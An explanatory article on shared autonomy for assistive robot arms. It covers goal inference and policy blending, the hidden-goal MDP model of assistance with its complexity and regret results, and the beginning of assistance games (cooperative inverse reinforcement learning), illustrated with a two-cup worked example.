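# Shared autonomy as a test of assistance under goal uncertainty, from decision-theoretic assistance to assistance games

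## Sharing control of a robot arm with someone whose goal is hidden

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and an assisting program together determine how a robot moves. Researchers have developed it largely for assistive arms, which people with little use of their own arms steer from a wheelchair or a table. It grew out of teleoperation, the control of a machine at a distance. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) lists a 1963 proposal among the first instances of assistance. The proposal was for manipulators that handled radioactive material and could turn a crank from an operator's imprecise inputs.

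The program that helps a person control a robot arm usually doesn't know what the person wants. This is a small physical case of a problem that any assistant has when the person it helps has not spelled out the goal. Computer scientists formalized the general problem in 2007 as decision-theoretic assistance, and again in 2016 as the assistance game, in which the person also acts strategically.

### Seven motions and one joystick

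Placing a robot hand at any position and angle takes six independent motions, three for position and three for orientation. Opening and closing the gripper is a seventh. A two-axis joystick controls only two at a time, so the usual solution is modal control, in which the user presses a button to switch the joystick between groups of motions, called modes. Covering all seven motions this way takes at least four modes. The JACO, a six-joint arm that Kinova makes for wheelchairs, comes with a joystick that also twists, which reduces the number to three. Other users have more limited inputs. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, lists sip-and-puff switches, head tilts, eye trackers and brain signals among the inputs in use, and notes that such signals can be noisy or intermittent.

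To eat, for example, the user drives the hand over the plate in one mode, changes mode to tilt the utensil, changes back to lower it, and repeats much of this on the way to the mouth, for every bite. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a JACO at home every day. All three found it hard to change modes, and they had trouble remembering which mode the arm was in. They said that simple tasks such as eating took too many movements, and they often gave these tasks up and relied on their caregivers.

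Herlant and colleagues then timed six able-bodied novices who used a similar Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar. Mode changes took 17.4% of the working time. This counts all the time the stick was still around a switch, so it includes thinking as well as button-pressing. The sample was small and the tasks did not include eating. But the participants' switching did not get noticeably faster over half an hour and more than 100 switches, and one of the interviewed users still complained after more than three years with the arm.

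*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) redefined the directions that the joystick controls, which cut completion times by 31% and mode switches by 33%. *LAMS* (Tao and Yang, 2025) used a language model to choose the mode from the context of the task, and its ten participants preferred it to the alternatives. With both systems, the person still has to steer the hand all the way to the object. A program that knew which object the person wanted could do much of that steering.

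### Why not ask?

The program could ask the user what their goal is. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that does roughly this. The arm stops above the plate and sends a live picture to a web app, the user selects a point on the piece of food they want, and the arm picks it up. Five people with motor impairments and one of the project's community researchers, who also has a motor impairment, ate meals with it in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. A community researcher later fed himself ten meals with it at home over five days. One of the people who helped design it, whose mother had been feeding him, said that with a robot "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge".

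Asking the user for the goal can work when the arm pauses at a natural point and one picture shows every candidate, but it suits continuous steering less well. Dragan and Srinivasa grant that a user could pick the exact grasp on a screen, but argue that inferring the goal from motion is often faster and more natural, and lets the person switch to another object just by steering elsewhere. Some of Herlant and colleagues' participants did change their minds, halfway through a movement, about where to grab an item. Herlant and colleagues add that systems in which the user only picks goals are easy to operate but often leave people less satisfied, because they lose control of the movement. How often the robot asks also matters. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, judged that a robot which treats its user as an oracle to consult "would likely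 be frustrating". These drawbacks don't rule out questions, but they explain why the designers of these systems first try to infer the goal from the joystick, which the person is already pushing.

### Predict, then blend

Many shared-autonomy systems work in two stages. The program predicts the single most likely goal from the person's inputs, and then assists toward that goal, more strongly the more confident it is. This is predict-then-act assistance. Dragan and Srinivasa gave the second stage its common form, which they call policy blending:

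robot's motion = (1 − α) U + α P

Here U is the motion the user commands, P is the motion the program would make toward the predicted goal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The user has plain teleoperation at α = 0, and the program controls the arm alone at α = 1. If the user pushes straight ahead while the program's motion is to the left, the hand moves diagonally between the two at α = 0.5.

Everything then depends on how α follows confidence. One measure that Dragan and Srinivasa suggest uses only distance. It is zero when the predicted goal is farther than some cutoff and rises steadily to 1 as the hand gets there. Another is the probability that the program gives its favoured goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use both. Their confidence term stays at zero until the probability b of the leading goal passes a threshold, which they illustrate with 0.6,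 and then climbs in a straight line:

α = (b − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6)

They multiply this by a distance term, so the robot takes most of the control only when it is both confident and near. If the user lets go of the stick, the robot carries on by itself. Dragan and Srinivasa later concluded from a user study, in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is, as well as on its confidence in the prediction.

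When the user's motion and the program's motion oppose each other, blending them can cancel both, and the arm might get stuck. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always push the arm out of such a spot unless the program opposes every possible input with exactly offsetting strength or holds still with full control of the arm.

A wrong prediction is a more common danger, because P then points at the wrong object. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe linear blending as still the typical method and note that the user generally cannot see the prediction and has to guess it from how the arm moves. They had 25 people steer an arm with a game controller and found that showing or speaking the predicted goal brought the prediction into line with the person's real goal and reduced corrective inputs.

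### The vocabulary of decision problems

A blending rule fixes how to mix two motions but gives no account of which motion would help most. For that one needs costs, and a way to add them up over time. The standard tool is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out together with the harder version described below. It has four parts:

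MDP = (X, A, T, C)

X is the set of states, such as the gripper's positions, and A is the set of actions. T is the rule that gives the next state, and C is the cost of taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Adding costs up to the end gives the cost-to-go, the expected total cost from the present state until the gripper reaches the goal. For a goal g and a robot that moves without error,

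V_g(x) = the minimum over actions a of [ C_g(x, a) + V_g(x′) ]

where x′ is the state that action a leads to, and V_g is zero at the goal itself. The best action is the one whose own cost, plus the cost-to-go from where it ends, is smallest.

A program that does not know g cannot use this formula directly. What it can hold is a belief, a probability for each goal given all that the user has done so far:

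b(g) = P(g | the user's inputs so far), with the b(g) adding up to 1

When a new input u arrives, Bayes' rule revises the belief. The program multiplies the old probability of each goal by how likely that input would be from someone who wanted that goal, and rescales so that the total is 1 again:

new b(g) = P(u | x, g) b(g) / [ sum over all goals h of P(u | x, h) b(h) ]

The rule needs P(u | x, g), a model of how people push a joystick when they want a given thing. The usual choice is the near-rational user model, also called the Boltzmann model:

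P(u | x, g) is proportional to exp( −β Q_g(x, u) )

Q_g(x, u) is the cost of input u plus the cost-to-go afterwards, so a push becomes exponentially less likely as this total rises. The parameter β sets how careful the person is. At β = 0 they push at random, and as β grows without limit, their chance of making a mistake goes to zero.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies it by arguing that if all one knows about a person is that their choices are good enough on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the least committal one that fits, meaning the one with the highest entropy. This is a reason to start from the formula when one knows little, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that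 random noise around the best choice cannot capture all the ways people fall short of it. The formula also implies that the odds between two actions never depend on which other actions are available, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* identifies this as the assumption that fails when actions are redundant. If a controller had two buttons that both moved the arm left, the model would treat them as separate options and predict a higher probability of moving left than if there were only one.

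The last piece joins the robot's position and the user's goal into one state, s = (x, g), of which the program sees x but not g. A decision problem with a hidden part like this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Javdani and colleagues cast shared autonomy in this form, with the user's inputs as the observations. The cost-to-go now depends on the belief as well as the position:

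V(x, b) = the minimum over a of [ sum over g of b(g) C_g(x, a) + the average of V(x′, b′) ]

The average is over the inputs the user might make next, and b′ is the belief after each one. An action can therefore be worth choosing partly for the information the program will have afterwards. This also makes the problem hard to solve, since the program must plan for every belief it might reach.

### Two cups

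Suppose a robot gripper is three steps from a fork in a path. Cup L is two steps to the left of the fork, and cup R is two steps to the right. The user wants one of the cups, and the program starts with the belief b(L) = b(R) = 0.5. Each step carries a penalty of 1. A step away from the wanted cup carries an additional penalty of 2, which can represent startling the user and making them correct the robot.

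The cost-to-go for either cup is 5 at the start and 2 at the fork. A wrong turn at the fork has a cost of 3 and leaves the gripper three steps from the cup the person wants, so reaching that cup from the fork has a total cost of 6 instead of 2. The program's only problem is to avoid this detour.

Only the robot moves the gripper. The user's joystick pushes are just evidence, a simplification that separates what the program learns from what the hand does. A sideways push points to the wanted cup with probability 0.8. A forward push is equally likely whichever cup the user wants, so under Bayes' rule it doesn't change the belief. The near-rational model can produce the 0.8. If the user chooses between left and right at the fork as though the push itself would move the gripper, the two options cost 2 and 6, and a β of about 0.35 makes a push toward the wanted cup four times as likely as a push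 toward the other.

Suppose the user pushes left once before each of the three steps to the fork. Each push multiplies the odds in favour of L by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Left pushes so far | Odds, L to R | Belief in L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |

A push to the right would divide the odds by 4, so one push each way returns the belief to 0.50. Multiplying the odds for every push treats each one as independent evidence. If the joystick drifts to the left, three left pushes are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so a belief of 0.98 is too high.

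The sum must exclude the robot's own steps. Javdani and colleagues warn that a program which treats the arm's whole path as the user's doing will raise the probability of whichever goal it already rated likeliest, because it has been steering the arm there. In the example, the belief changes only when the user pushes.

If we ignore distance, the threshold rule of Liu and colleagues would give the robot confidence terms of 0, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.96 for the four beliefs. The rule therefore offers no help before the first push, even though the path to both cups is the same for three steps.

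A robot arm is a useful test case for research on assistants in general. Its program has to infer a person's goal from their behaviour, as other assistants often do, but its help consists of movements, which researchers can time. Javdani and colleagues compared two kinds of assistance by how long people took to grasp an object and how much joystick input they needed. The experimenter can also know the person's goal, which is rarely possible when an assistant helps someone with a vaguer aim. Dragan and Srinivasa put two objects on a table and told each of eight users which one to pick up, so they could check every prediction against the assigned goal. Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where, as *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) observes, failures have minor consequences and researchers can control a system's assumptions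 tightly. People at home sometimes change their minds while reaching for a cup, which participants have no reason to do when the cup is assigned to them.

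## Assistance as a decision problem with a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents a general model of assistants, such as programs that store files, sort email or open doors in a house. A robot arm that has to find out which of two cups its user wants is one instance of this model. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007 as the assistant POMDP and later renamed it the hidden-goal Markov decision process, or hidden-goal MDP.

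### The model

An episode starts when a person picks a goal and does not disclose it. This person is the principal, the one whom the assistant serves (Fern and colleagues write "agent"). The principal and the assistant then take turns, one action each, until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the principal does, but not the goal. Nine elements define the model:

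(S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G)

- S is the set of world states. In the two-cup example, these are the positions of the gripper.
- G is the finite set of goals, here cup L and cup R.
- A is the set of the principal's actions, here pushes of the joystick.
- A′ is the set of the assistant's actions, here the robot's steps. It normally includes doing nothing.
- T(s, g, a, s′) is the probability that action a, by either side, leads from state s to state s′ when the goal is g. Usually g makes no difference. The model allows it to, because the effect of some actions, such as telling the assistant something, depends on what the principal has in mind.
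- R(s, g, a) is the reward for an action, which is a cost with the sign reversed. It counts the assistant's actions as well as the principal's, always from the principal's point of view.
- π(a | s, g) is the principal's policy, the probability that they take action a in state s when they want g. It need not be a good policy.
- I_S and I_G are the probability distributions that supply the starting state and the goal. I_G is also the assistant's belief before the principal has done anything.

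The assistant aims to maximize the expected total reward of the episode. Its policy has to depend on the whole history, not just the current state, because earlier actions may be evidence about the goal. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each step combines its own action with the principal's reply. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one for each goal, and the assistant has to work out which one it is in.

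Fern and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the assistance POMDP is as hard to solve as POMDPs in general. It looks easier because only the principal's goal is hidden, the goal never changes, and every action the principal takes gives direct evidence about it.

### Why the exact solution is out of reach

They prove that deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given expected reward over a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest in this class, and no known method solves every instance of one in polynomial time.

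The result holds even when every action has a fixed outcome. For POMDPs in general, fixed outcomes put the problem in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe to be easier. They don't make a hidden-goal MDP easier in this way, because the principal can still act at random, which has the same effect as random outcomes in other POMDPs.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula with variables that are true or false, such as

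for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂)

Each bracketed clause becomes a possible goal, and the principal secretly picks one at random. The two sides then set the variables in order, with the principal flipping a coin for each "for every" variable and the assistant choosing a value for each "there is" variable. At the end the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 otherwise.

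In this example the assistant can always earn 1 by giving x₂ the opposite value to x₁, which makes both clauses true. Adding a third clause, (x₁ or not x₂), makes the formula false. When the coin makes x₁ false, the first clause is true only if x₂ is true, and the third only if x₂ is false, so the assistant can satisfy only two of the three clauses. When the coin makes x₁ true, it can satisfy all three, so its best expected reward is 5/6. An expected reward of 1 is possible exactly when the formula is true. Any method that answered the question for every assistance problem would therefore decide the truth of every such formula, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

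The principal in this construction acts at random, so their actions carry practically no information about the goal until the episode ends, when the assistant can no longer use it. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with those that an assistant is likely to meet. A person's actions usually give some evidence of their goal, as when someone who wants a cup moves toward it. The theorem rules out a method that solves every hidden-goal MDP efficiently, but leaves open how well a simple method does when the principal's actions are informative.

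### Offers that cost nothing when they are wrong

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, narrowed the model to get a guarantee. In a general hidden-goal MDP, the principal may act so badly alone that their actions reveal little about their goal. They may also ignore useful help, and the assistant may leave them worse off than without it. The narrower model, the helper-action MDP, excludes all these cases.

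For each action aᵢ that the principal can take, the assistant has a helper action hᵢ that makes aᵢ easier, such as opening a door that the principal could walk through. Let Π(s, g) be the set of actions that the principal finds acceptable in state s when their goal is g. When the assistant offers hᵢ, the principal always takes aᵢ if it is in Π(s, g), and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, the principal takes an action from Π(s, g) and the assistant receives no reward. The next state depends only on what the principal does, so a wrong offer has no penalty beyond the missed reward.

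Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, because random events in the environment can take the place of the coin flips. But Fern and Tadepalli prove that a simple rule comes close. They measure its regret, which is the reward it misses compared with an assistant that knows the goal. That assistant earns 1 at every step, so the regret is the number of offers the principal rejects.

Under this rule, the assistant considers only the goals that the principal's actions have not ruled out, and gives each its original probability from I_G. It then offers help with the action that is acceptable for goals with the largest total probability. It doesn't look ahead, and it ignores evidence that makes a goal less likely without ruling it out.

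The expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of I_G. Entropy, measured here in bits, is a measure of uncertainty: it is 0 when one goal is certain and log₂ of the number of goals when all are equally likely. The proof rests on the fact that each rejection at least halves the probability that remains on the list. Let W be the probability on the list before an offer, and let W_h be the part of it that belongs to goals under which the offer is acceptable. The principal rejects the offer and does something else, action a. Let W_a be the part that belongs to goals under which a is acceptable, and r the probability that remains after the rejection. Then:

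r ≤ W_a ≤ W_h

The first inequality holds because only goals that make a acceptable survive, and the second because the rule offered the action with the largest share. Also:

r ≤ W − W_h

This holds because a principal with any goal that made the offer acceptable would have taken it. Adding the two gives 2r ≤ W. After n rejections, at most 2⁻ⁿ of the probability is left. The true goal g never leaves the list, so its own probability I_G(g) cannot be larger than that, and therefore

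n ≤ log₂( 1 / I_G(g) )

This limits the rejections in any episode with goal g. Averaging over goals gives

expected rejections ≤ sum over g of I_G(g) log₂( 1 / I_G(g) )

and the right-hand side is the entropy of I_G.

In the two-cup example, suppose the user moves the gripper and the program only prepares the next step. The path has three steps to the fork and two more to either cup. Moving forward suits either goal, so the user accepts the program's first three offers. At the fork, left and right each have a probability of 0.5. If the program offers left, a user who wants R rejects the offer, which leaves R as the only possible goal, so the last offer succeeds. On average the program misses half an offer out of five. The entropy is 1 bit, so the bound allows one miss. If L has a prior probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the program misses a tenth of an offer on average.

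The bound doesn't depend on how long the task is. The user rejects at most one offer with two goals, and at most three with eight equally likely goals. No policy can do much better in the worst case. If the paths to the goals branch like a binary tree, every policy has an even chance of a rejection at each fork, so its expected regret is at least half the entropy. Fern and colleagues leave the gap between half the entropy and the full entropy as an open problem.

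The rule also works with a wrong prior. If the assistant uses probabilities I′ instead of the true I_G, the same proof applies, and the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one is from the other. For example, if the cups are equally likely but the assistant starts with a probability of 0.9 for L, the bound rises from 1 to about 1.74. An assistant with no information about the prior can treat all goals as equally likely, and the principal will then reject at most log₂ |G| offers in any episode, where |G| is the number of goals.

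The rule is exactly optimal if each goal makes only one action acceptable in each state. The principal's next action is then the same whatever the assistant offers, so the offer cannot change what the assistant learns, and the best offer is the one most likely to be accepted now. When several actions are acceptable, an offer can steer the principal to one of them, which affects which goals the assistant can rule out afterwards. Looking ahead then has some value, but finding the policy with the fewest rejections in the worst case is NP-complete for a fixed number of acceptable actions above one, even when every action has a fixed outcome.

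The proof fails if the principal makes mistakes. Elimination is safe only if the true goal stays on the list, so the principal must never take an action that is unacceptable for their own goal. A user whose joystick pushes point to the wanted cup 80% of the time violates this condition, and one stray push would remove the right cup from the list. If the assistant instead keeps every goal that could have produced the push, it never eliminates anything.

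### Doors, recipes and folders

In their experiments, Fern and colleagues had the assistant keep a probability for every goal instead of eliminating goals. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and scores each action by its expected cost, averaged over the goals. One way to estimate this cost is hindsight optimization, which acts as if the goal will become known after the next step. Another is rollout, which simulates the assistant taking one action and the person then finishing alone. The assistant starts with the near-rational user model and adjusts it to each person's habits as it watches them.

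The first test was a computer game on a grid of 49 squares. Each square has four doors, and the player has to open one to move on. An opened door closes again after one time step. The player has to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold, and gets a penalty of 1 for every door they open themselves. After each move the assistant may open a door for them. Opening the wrong door leaves the player no worse off than opening none, so the assistant never has a reason to do nothing, and the game is a helper-action MDP.

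Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University played it in a single session. Hindsight optimization with a fixed model of the player cut the number of actions by 51%, and rollout with an updated model cut it by 55%. Opening one of the four doors at random would save 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would save only 78%, because the player always opens the first door. Both methods' savings were therefore about halfway between those of random and perfect help. The savings are relative to the fewest actions a player could need without help, not the number the students took alone, so they probably understate the benefit.

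These figures allow a rough check on the theory. If an assistant that knows the goal saves every door but one, and this comes to 78%, an average trip has about 4.5 doors. The students opened 45% to 49% of these, or about two per trip. One was the first door, so they rejected roughly one offer per trip. This is consistent with the bound, since the entropy of three equally likely items is 1.58 bits, though the assistant used a different method from the one in the theorem and the students did not always take the shortest path. Some followed a fixed route whatever doors the assistant opened. Even on roundabout routes the savings were about half, and the students said in a survey afterwards that they liked the assistant's tolerance of these detours.

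In the second test, the students cooked dishes on screen from eight recipes, with six ingredients on two shelves. They could fetch the ingredients in any order but had to mix them before heating them. The assistant could take several actions in a row, and it could do everything except pour ingredients or put them back on the shelf. Fern and colleagues ruled out pouring because nobody can undo it. Hindsight optimization saved 54% of the students' actions, and adding rollout raised this to 64%. With hindsight optimization alone, the assistant tended to wait until one recipe was much more likely than the others, while with rollout it acted earlier.

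The kitchen is not a helper-action MDP, since the player cannot ignore an ingredient that is already on the table. No theorem covers these results. The assistant still did well, but its designers had manually removed the most damaging mistake from its options.

Both methods ignore the value of gathering information. To find out how much this hurts performance, Fern and colleagues added a search that looks a few steps ahead and samples one or two possible futures at each step. They tested the search on simulated players that imitated the students.

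| Steps ahead, futures sampled | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 54% | 0.03 | 64% | 0.01 |
| 2, 1 | 59% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 2, 2 | 60% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.19 |
| 3, 1 | 60% | 0.38 | 63% | 0.17 |
| 3, 2 | 62% | 2.61 | 65% | 1.00 |

In the doorman game, the deepest search saved 8 percentage points more than no search but took over 80 times as long per action. In the kitchen game, it made no significant difference. The search in the doorman game used exactly the model that drove the simulated player, so the gain would probably be smaller with a real person. The assistant could not ask questions in either game, and questions are the kind of action for which looking ahead for information should be most useful. Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of lookahead to be enough to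 handle them.

The third test used real records but no live users. An existing program suggested three folders whenever someone opened or saved a file, and took the user straight to its first choice. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 such requests over 226 folders. The existing program needed an average of 1.37 clicks per request, compared with 2.6 for the suggestions built into Windows and 1.23 for the hidden-goal assistant. Unlike the existing program, the assistant revised its suggestions whenever the user clicked past them and allowed for folders the user had never opened. Each change alone gave a smaller gain.

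A 2006 companion paper with the same main title, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, compares an earlier version of this assistant with the old program. The old program reached the right folder immediately more often because it chose from a shorter list, but the assistant eliminated the cases that took more than six clicks. The tests used a simulated user that accepted any suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise took the best route. The model assumes people behave this way, so the tests could not show how well the assistant works when they don't.

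The same companion paper describes one such case, in which someone who doesn't know where an ingredient is opens several cupboards to look for it. No recipe calls for opening cupboards without taking anything out, so these actions make the assistant's belief about the goal inaccurate. The proposed remedy is to treat the person's knowledge as a second hidden quantity, which makes the problem larger.

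Another assumption is that the goal stays fixed. In the doorman and kitchen studies, the experimenters assigned the goals because people in informal trials had changed their goals partway through, according to an early workshop version of the paper by Fern and colleagues.

### An arm in the same terms

Teleoperation fits this model quite closely. Javdani and colleagues set up their POMDP for a robot arm in 2015, and a later version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), explicitly classes it as a hidden-goal MDP. The table matches teleoperation to the model.

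| Element | Hidden-goal MDP | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| State | World state s, which the assistant sees | Position and angle of the hand, x |
| Goal | g, fixed for the episode | The object that the user wants, fixed for the reach; any suitable grasp of it counts |
| User input | The principal's action | Joystick command u, which corresponds to a velocity of the hand |
| Robot action | The assistant's action, which may be to do nothing | A velocity a, which the program picks after reading u |
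| Transition | T(s, g, a, s′) | The hand moves by a alone (2015) or by u and a together (2017); the goal stays the same |
| Cost | Reward R with the sign reversed | C_g(x, u, a), which depends on the distance to the nearest suitable grasp; the 2015 version adds a penalty for departing from u |
| Observation | The principal's actions | The commands u, read through the user model P(u \| x, g) |

The main formal difference is that states and actions are continuous and the program updates its motion 50 times a second, whereas the players of the doorman game moved one square at a time.

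If d is the distance from the hand to a grasp position, each step costs a constant α when d is larger than a cutoff δ, and αd/δ when the hand is closer. Javdani and colleagues chose this cost because people move quickly and steadily when far from an object and slow down to line up the hand. They use the same function as the user's cost for prediction and as the robot's cost for assistance.

The two entries for the transition look like different designs, but they come to nearly the same thing. In the 2015 version the robot alone moves the hand, and a term (a − u)² penalizes it for departing from the user's command. Suppose that over one small step the remaining cost changes in a straight line with the robot's motion, with slope c. The robot then minimizes

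c a + (a − u)²

and the minimum is at a = u − c/2. The robot carries out the user's command in full and adds a push of its own, −c/2. In the 2017 version the user's command moves the hand directly and the robot adds its push on top. In both cases the push is the same whether the user steers with it or against it. A command can change the robot's contribution only by changing its belief about the goal or the position of the hand.

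### Evidence from the user alone

The belief update therefore has to exclude the robot's own steps, or the robot's movement toward its guess will count as evidence for that guess. Javdani and colleagues trace this error to a common shortcut, which Dragan and Srinivasa also used, of inferring the target object only from where the hand started and where it is now. The shortcut is valid only when the user alone has moved the hand.

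In the two-cup example, the user wants R but pushes left once at the fork by mistake, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for L. The robot then steps left. A program that counts this step as another left push raises the odds to 16 to 1, although the user has done nothing more. When the user then pushes right, the odds fall only to 4 to 1, and the robot carries on to the wrong cup. If the program had counted only the user's pushes, the odds would be even.

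Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities of the user's inputs and nothing else:

P(inputs | g) = product over time steps t of P(u_t | x_t, g)

Bayes' rule requires this. The robot picks its action from what it has already observed, so given that history, the action is equally probable whichever goal the user has. That factor therefore cancels when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The position x_t stays in the formula, even though the robot helped to bring the hand there, because a left push at the fork is different evidence about the goal from a left push when the hand is already past the left cup. Fern and colleagues likewise leave the belief unchanged after each of the assistant's actions.

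The same problem can arise, to a lesser extent, through the cost function. Javdani and colleagues note that when the user stays close to an object, probability shifts to that object, because staying there has a low cost for someone who wants it and a high cost for everyone else. If the robot has carried the hand there, and the program counts a resting joystick as an input, the user adds evidence for that object by doing nothing. Doing nothing is some evidence, since a user who saw the hand approach the wrong cup would probably object. But the user model includes the assumption that people ignore the robot, so the program interprets their stillness as if they had steered to the cup on their own.

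### Where the arm departs from the model

A hidden-goal MDP describes assisted teleoperation well, but a helper-action MDP does not, because it assumes that the next state never depends on the assistant's offer. That assumption fits an assistant that opens doors, since someone who finds the wrong door open can ignore it and open another with the same effort as without an assistant. In assisted teleoperation, the robot's action changes the state, so if the arm moves the wrong way, the user has to bring it back. The entropy bound holds only for helper-action MDPs, so it does not apply to assisted teleoperation.

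In the two-cup example, a robot that turns at the fork with a belief of 0.5 and no further push incurs a total penalty of 2 if it is right and 6 if it is wrong. The average is 4, compared with 2 for a robot that knows the goal. If the penalty for a step away from the wanted cup rises from 2 to 100, perhaps because the hand is holding hot soup, the average rises to 53. The entropy is still 1 bit, so no function of the entropy alone can limit the loss. The robot could also wait for another push, but it has to weigh the penalty of 1 per step against the risk of a wrong turn. The assistant in the doorman game never faces this choice, because opening some door is never worse than opening none.

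Fern and colleagues allow rewards of different sizes by multiplying the bound by the largest reward. Doing the same with the penalty for a wrong step would not be enough to extend the proof to a robot arm, because the proof also needs every mistake to be informative. In the helper-action model, a rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. When an arm goes the wrong way, the user may push back weakly or late, or may have let go of the stick. Even a clear push to the right only divides the odds by 4 in the two-cup example and rules out neither cup. The arm can therefore make several mistakes in a row, each leaving the hand farther away, before the belief favors the correct goal.

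Fern and Tadepalli limit their results to "unobtrusively assisting a competent agent". Some assistance with robot arms comes close to this. If a program only highlights the object it has picked out and waits for the user to confirm before moving, the user can ignore its mistakes, apart from the time it takes to look at the highlight. Fern and colleagues claim only that a wrong door or shortcut adds no physical effort, and they did not measure the attention it takes. Their kitchen assistant was not allowed to pour, and similarly, in the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, only the user could close the robot's hand.

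Fern and colleagues also expected people's actions to reveal their goals quickly, so that an assistant would seldom need to gather information. This is less clear for a robot arm. In a feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a predict-then-act program took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help. The delay reflects both how little the early inputs revealed and the program's rule, which based confidence on the hand's distance to the nearest target. Still, pieces of food on one plate lie close together, so the first inputs toward any of them look much alike, whereas the doorman's items were in different parts of a grid.

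Both models also treat the principal as unaware of the assistant. The policy π depends on the state and the goal, and would be the same if nobody were helping. People in these studies did not always behave that way. Some players of the doorman game kept to their route, but others went through whichever doors the assistant opened. When grasping objects with the arm, some people let the robot do most of the work and made only small corrections, while others pushed against its motion. A small push from someone relying on the robot means something different from the same push by someone steering alone, but an assistant that assumes a fixed π interprets both the same way.

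## Assistance games, in which the person also acts strategically

Someone who knows that a robot is trying to infer their goal may push the joystick differently from someone who steers alone. A hidden-goal problem can't represent this because it fixes the principal's policy π in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model in which the principal also chooses a policy. Its name comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older problem of inferring the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. Later papers often call the model the assistance game.

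IRL alone is not enough to make a robot helpful. A robot could infer from people's behavior in the morning that they want coffee, but if it adopted their reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the assistant's objective from the start is to maximize the principal's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

### The rules

The two players, the principal and the assistant, act in the same world and receive the same reward. Eight elements define the game:

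M = (S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ)

- S is the set of world states, as in a hidden-goal problem.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the principal and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what the principal wants, and only the principal sees it. In the two-cup example Θ contains just L and R, but θ can also be a number, such as how much someone values one product over another.
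- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players get at each step.
- P₀ is the common prior, the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The assistant's choice may depend only on the states and actions so far, so it cannot read θ off the rewards. A pair of policies has the value

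J(π_H, π_R) = expected value of [ R₀ + γ R₁ + γ² R₂ + … ]

where R_t is the reward at step t. The optimal pair is the one with the highest J. It represents the best that the two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the principal learned θ.

The assistant's starting belief is the common prior, which the principal also knows. A principal who knows how the assistant updates can therefore follow that belief through the game.

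The principal has a reason to teach the assistant, and the assistant has a reason to learn, because both earn more when the assistant is informed. The reward has no separate term for either. Economists study a similar relation between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own, while in an assistance game the only obstacle is that the assistant does not know θ. The off-switch game, a model of when a robot has reason to let a person turn it off, has the same structure.

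### Paperclips and staples

IRL normally assumes that the person it observes does the task as well as possible without taking the observer into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies to prove that this can be the wrong way to behave in front of a learner.

The person goes first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially believes that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After the person acts, the robot's best choice is the option worth the most at the average θ under its updated belief.

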